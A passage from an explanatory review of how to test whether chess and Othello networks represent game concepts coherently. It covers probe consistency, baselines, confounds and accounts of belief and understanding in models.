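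| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 equals the gap between an even position and one where the engine's expected score is 75%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8, but its estimate after that move was 0%.

The first and last rows partly reflect how the tests work. To test rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues generated artificial positions of a kind rare in master games and recorded the largest difference over seven transformations. Swapping the sides may cause few failures because programs like AlphaZero usually receive the board from the point of view of the player to move. The two positions are then almost the same input, so the network's evaluations would agree whatever it had learned.

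More search made the engine more consistent, but only slowly. Eight times as many search steps cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found all four kinds of failure in Stockfish too.

An engine can play well despite inconsistent evaluations, partly because it only has to rank the available moves. If it overrates every move in a position by 0.2, it still chooses the same one. The tests show that a superhuman engine can break simple rules of consistency, so a few violations between probes wouldn't prove that a network understands chess badly. But the tests ran the whole engine, including its search, so they don't show whether the concepts inside the network contradict each other.

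### High scores from the labels or the input

When probe outputs violate the logic of the game, at least one of them must be wrong, so accurate probes can score well whether or not the network connects their concepts. A high consistency score may only mean that the concepts are easy to compute from the board.

A researcher can check a high consistency score by fitting the same kind of probe, with the same labels, to the raw board. If the raw-board probes contradict each other as rarely as the network probes do, the score is no evidence that the network's computation connects the concepts.

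The result of this comparison depends on how much information the baseline includes, as Garg shows for the accuracy of Othello board probes. Garg measures each probe against both the floor set by simple facts about the input and a ceiling, the best accuracy that the full input allows. In Othello the ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

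share of headroom = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg calculated three floors, each with more information than the one before, but none of them takes flips into account.

| Information behind the floor | Floor | Share recovered by linear black/white probe | Share recovered by linear probe relative to the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 62% | 33% | 96% |
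| Also the latest moves | 66% | 24% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 80–81% | −30% | 92% |

The black/white probe seems to detect something the network has computed, but only when the floor leaves out who placed each disc. Garg adds that a floor that roughly estimated the flips would be even higher and would lower these shares.

A researcher could apply the same idea to contradictions, with no violations as the ceiling:

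share of violations removed = 1 − (conditional rate for the network) / (conditional rate for the floor)

If the network's probes have a conditional violation rate of 10% and the floor's rate is 40%, the network's rate is 75% lower than the floor's. If the floor's rate is 12%, the same 10% rate is only 17% lower. As in any comparison of violation rates, the network's probes and the floor's probes should output yes equally often.

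For chess, the floors could start with the number of pieces on each side, then add which pieces stand near the king. They can't include unlimited computation on the full board, because the board determines every label, so a powerful enough classifier would make no mistakes.

A network with random weights is another useful baseline. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* trained agents on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards and probed copies saved during training. In the 6 × 6 agent, probes could already detect a material advantage and an available checkmate at the start of training, but detected check only weakly. The study attributes this to the network's size and to its skip connections, which carry information from the input past intermediate layers. A material advantage is easy to detect because it depends only on how many pieces each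 side has. The checkmate probe may also have relied on piece counts, since a player with many more pieces is more likely to have a checkmate available.

Probes for two concepts could satisfy an implication between them before the network had learned anything. A researcher should therefore fit the same probes to an untrained copy of the network, at the same layer and with thresholds that make them output yes as often as the probes on the trained network. Training can explain only the amount by which the trained network's consistency score exceeds the untrained copy's.

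### High scores from a shared cue

Two probes may also agree because both rely on the same superficial cue. A pawn can only give check from a square next to the king, so an enemy pawn next to the king would be a useful cue for the pawn-check probe and, to a lesser extent, the check probe.

Suppose the white king is on g3. A black pawn gives check from f4 or h4, but not from the other six squares around the king. If both probes relied on the shortcut, they would output yes for all eight squares. The outputs would never violate the implication, but both probes would be wrong on six of the squares unless another piece gave check.

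As a control, the researcher should test positions where the shortcut fails, such as those with a pawn on one of the six squares but no check, and report how often both probes output yes. Testing positions where a distant rook or bishop gives check, with no pawn near the king, would show whether the check probe works without the shortcut.

However, researchers can't separate a pawn check from a check, because every pawn check is a check under the rules. A pawn check therefore never occurs in training without a check, and this alone could give the two concepts' directions an orderly relationship. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* explains how, starting from the observation that closely related words, such as "tree" and "plant", appear near each other more often than distantly related ones. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that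 the main directions in a model built from these frequencies first separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. It also found this pattern in word2vec, a simple model based on which words occur together, and in the language model Gemma 2B.

An orderly arrangement of the directions for "pawn check", "knight check" and "check" would therefore be weak evidence that a chess network derives one concept from another.

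A researcher could test this explanation by training two small networks, one on games with many pawn checks and the other on games with few. The small-board environment makes this possible because users can choose the starting position. If the angle between the two concepts' directions changed with the frequency of pawn checks, co-occurrence would be at least part of the explanation.

### High scores from probes trained to agree

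Some methods make probes consistent by design, so a high consistency score would partly reflect the method. For example, a researcher could penalise contradictions during training, derive two concepts from one classifier, or adjust the outputs afterwards.

An experiment with language models suggests that enforcing one rule may not improve consistency on others. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events and instructed it to consider each question together with its opposite. With this instruction, large contradictions between the probabilities of an event and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of 175 question pairs. Contradictions between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3% of 104 questions. That increase is about five questions and could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

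To rule out this explanation, a researcher should fit each probe separately, using only that probe's labels. Using different games for each probe would be a stronger safeguard, because two probes fitted to the same games may pick up the same chance patterns. If the aim is to build consistent probes, the researcher should test them on rules that were not used in training.

### From agreement between probes to shared structure

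A score that passed all these controls would be good evidence that training had made the probes' outputs more consistent. But the network could still have a separate, accurate detector for each of the two concepts. To tell whether it does or whether the concepts share structure, researchers would need to change what the network represents, not just read it.

A researcher could test whether two concepts depend on the same representation of a piece by editing that representation. For example, a white king might stand on g3 while a black pawn on f4 gives the only check. The researcher could shift the activations in an early layer so that the square probes decode f4 as empty, then run the pawn-check and check probes several layers later. If both concepts depend on the edited representation, both probes should switch to no. If only the pawn-check probe switches, the check probe must be getting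 its information from somewhere else.

The probes should read a later layer than the one the researcher edits. In the edited layer, a linear probe's output changes whenever its direction overlaps with the edit, even if the network doesn't use the connection. The researcher should also try edits of the same size in other directions. In the chess transformer, shifting the pin direction had an effect, but it looked less impressive once shifting the alignment direction turned out to have a larger one.

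### Low scores that come from the test

A low score can come from a probe that is too simple. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrate this with a network trained to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then reconstruct it. After training, it reconstructed positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly all the information. Pálsson and Björnsson probed these numbers for two easy concepts, whether White has a queen and whether a white queen is on d1. As training went on, the linear probe's accuracy rose and then fell, although the reconstruction kept improving or was already perfect. The accuracy of a small neural-network probe followed the improvement much better.

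In such a network, linear probes could increasingly contradict each other even as the information about both concepts became more complete. Repeating the test with a more flexible probe would reveal this. But a flexible probe can compute a concept that the network doesn't represent, so the raw-board and untrained-network baselines are even more important than with a linear probe.

The small-board agents may be an example. Linear probes detected check only weakly in the 4 × 5 agent throughout training, which the study describes as surprising because the agent seemed to play optimally. Perfect play on this board leads to a draw, and the agent drew nearly all its games against itself, but this is limited evidence of optimal play. The probes also had a penalty that favours compact representations, so the agent might represent check in a form that these probes can't read. Or it might manage without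 a strong representation of check.

Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how much a concept matters. Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's evaluation network without positions that contained a particular concept, then played 9,000 games between each version and the normal one. Removing positions where only one side had a pair of bishops lowered the rating by 21.7 points, and removing the equivalent positions for knights lowered it by 10.0. Yet probes on the normal network detected the two concepts with almost the same accuracy.

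Across six concepts, a concept's importance had a correlation of 0.69 with the accuracy of its linear probe and 0.83 with the drop in accuracy when the concept was missing from the training data. With only six concepts, both figures are very uncertain. A standard 95% interval around 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96.

Subtracting the probe's accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlation to 0.64, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that this baseline wasn't helpful. Their result is evidence against using the baseline to judge importance, but it can still show how much of a probe's accuracy was present before the network was trained.

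Two probes may also read from parts of the network that store information differently. Deeper in Stockfish's network, the calculation splits into eight branches, and the number of pieces on the board determines which one runs. A single probe fitted to all eight might fail because each branch represents the concept in its own way. The researcher could fit and test probes within one branch at a time. In other networks, fitting both probes to the same layer avoids a similar problem. Repeating the count of violations over a range of thresholds shows whether a poor threshold caused them.

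A definition that doesn't match what the network represents is harder to detect. Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human play, has an attention head that at first looked like a detector of knight forks. When researchers switched it off in 100 positions with a knight fork, the network's raw score for the forking move fell by 2.78 on average. Switching off any other head in that layer changed the score by at most 0.14.

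The researchers then tested other kinds of moves. In 250 positions where a pawn forked the king and queen, switching off the head changed the score by only 0.10, in the opposite direction. For poor knight moves that attacked nothing new, switching it off raised the score by 0.78. They concluded that the head rates knight moves in general and mostly lowers the scores of pointless ones.

If a researcher had used this head as a probe for "fork" and tested the implication "a pawn fork is a fork", most pawn forks would probably have counted as violations. The low score would have suggested that the network's concepts of a fork were badly connected, when the mistake was calling the head a fork detector. Testing a concept on examples chosen to look different from the usual ones, as these researchers did with pawn forks, can reveal such mistakes before anyone counts violations.

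Finally, a score may get worse on unusual positions because the data have changed rather than the network's representation. Garg found this in transformers trained to combine the results of several noisy studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

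In chess and Othello, the ceiling for rule-based concepts stays at 100%, but the floor can change because superficial cues work better on some positions than on others. Researchers comparing violation rates on ordinary chess and Chess960 should therefore recalculate the floor for each.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Philosophers have asked a similar question about language models: when does something inside a model count as a belief? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

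- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and probability, gives the same answer when the wording changes, and also covers combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

A violation rate measures part of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is too weak because many properties other than truth are coherent, such as "most Westerners believe this sentence" and "this sentence is true in some other possible world". A probe could detect one of these properties and give perfectly logical answers without detecting what the model takes to be true.

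Similarly, suppose a set of chess probes always described the position as it was before each player's latest move. That position occurred in the game, so the outputs would satisfy every rule of chess, and counting violations could not show that the probes were describing the wrong position. Two ordinary moves change at most four squares, so the probes would usually still label at least 60 of the 64 squares (94%) correctly.

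Accuracy is easier to test in chess than in language. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can test a language model's accuracy only on settled questions, where truth may coincide with some other property. In their earlier experiments, probes reached over 80% accuracy on statements of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A chess program can label any legal position, so researchers can create positions that separate a concept from its usual cues.

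Uniformity would mean that the same probe for check works in openings, endgames and Chess960. Maia-2's probes meet part of this standard, since they transferred well between rating settings. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity in language models, where the direction that separates true from false statements about cities changes when the statements contain a negation.

To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers can change it and check whether performance gets worse in the expected way. If a language model represents that umbrellas keep people dry, pushing that representation towards "false" might lead it to recommend walking in the rain without one. In chess, pushing "this rook is pinned" towards "false" should make a network give more weight to moves that take the rook off the line of the pin. A network can also contain coherent information that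 it doesn't use. At low ratings, Maia-2's activations contained better moves than the ones it played.

Meeting all four criteria would be strong evidence that a network represents a chess concept, but it wouldn't show that two concepts share any structure. Separate detectors for "a pawn gives check" and "in check" could both be accurate, work in every kind of position and influence the network's moves. They would also be coherent with each other, because the rules they learned are coherent.

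### Whether incoherent training data excuses contradictions

It may be unreasonable to expect coherence from a model trained on contradictory data. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) considers this objection for language models. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model that captured it perfectly would reproduce them. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, even if their evidence about it sometimes conflicts.

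Hofweber and colleagues accept the objection for models that have only learned to predict text. They argue that it no longer holds after further training that rewards truthful answers, because the model's internal states then acquire the purpose of being true. Inconsistent beliefs would defeat that purpose, since they can't all be true.

The objection is weak when applied to the rules of a game. Every legal sequence of moves leads to exactly one board, and no game contains a pawn check that isn't a check. This holds even for games between weak players, because a chess website won't accept an illegal move. Networks trained on such games have no contradictory examples to learn from, so a real contradiction between rule-based concepts must come from the network rather than the data.

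A network's evaluations may be inconsistent because its training data is. Human players disagree about which moves are good, and a network that predicts their moves has to reflect that disagreement. The chess transformer that plays without search learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and Stockfish also failed the consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela. If that transformer rated two equivalent positions differently, it might be accurately copying an inconsistency in Stockfish. Tests of unified understanding should therefore keep rules about check, pins and captures separate from relations between evaluations such as "White is winning".

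Legal training data don't guarantee a coherent representation, though. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only for prediction may build a model of the world, but that this world model succeeds if it helps with prediction, whether or not it is true. In Othello, some discs have no effect on which moves are currently legal. A network that represented their colours inconsistently might still predict the next move equally well, although the mistake could matter later in the game. If consistency arises because it helps with prediction, violations should be more common where they don't affect which moves are legal. A researcher could test this by separating violations that would change the list of legal moves from those that wouldn't.

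### Understanding as connection and belief as aiming at truth

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers. In conceptual understanding, a model links different forms of the same thing. In state-of-the-world understanding, it links concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. In principled understanding, it replaces many memorised facts with one compact mechanism that connects them.

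In chess, the first tier would require a single representation of check that covers checks by pawns, knights and rooks. The second tier, in either chess or Othello, would require a representation of the current board that the network updates after every move. In Othello, the third tier would require something like a general procedure for finding flanked discs instead of hundreds of separate detectors.

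For the first tier, Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to images of it, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present. When researchers amplified the feature, the model began describing itself as the bridge. The supposed fork detector in Maia-3 fails similar tests, because it hardly affects pawn forks and also supports good knight moves that aren't forks.

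A low violation rate fits all three tiers, so it can't show which one a network has reached. How the rate changes during training might be a better clue. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly handles new ones well, usually while becoming simpler inside. If a network replaced many separate rules with one procedure, its violations on common and rare patterns might fall at about the same time. If it kept adding separate detectors, violations on common patterns should fall first. Testing this would require copies of the network saved throughout training, like those McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero.

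Beckmann and Queloz also expect higher and lower tiers to exist side by side in the same model. A model could then use a general procedure for most positions and shortcuts for the rest. An average score would hide this difference, which is a reason to report violations separately for different kinds of position.

Hofweber and colleagues give an account of belief rather than understanding, but it leads to a different view of the same networks. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but they count those states as beliefs only if they are supposed to be true, so that a false one is defective. Belief differs in this way from imagination, since it isn't a mistake to imagine something false. On this account, a network trained only to predict moves would have no beliefs about the board, however accurate and well connected its concepts were, unless truth was one of the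 aims of its training.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model might have beliefs if its developers chose its training text because it was true, but not if the text merely happened to be true. Two developers could train identical networks on the same game records, one because the records were accurate and the other because they were convenient. The first network might then have beliefs and the second not, but no test of their activations could tell them apart. Consistency scores are therefore more relevant to Beckmann and Queloz's account, which depends on how a network works inside.

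The two accounts also differ on what training selects for. Beckmann and Queloz draw on an argument that training, as a form of selection, can give an internal state the function of representing something, so that the state can be wrong. Hofweber and colleagues hold that training on prediction alone selects states only for how well they help predict the data. This difference is smaller in a board game than in language, because a wrong belief about the position often leads to a wrong prediction about which moves are legal. The accounts differ mainly on mistakes about the board that have no effect on the moves.
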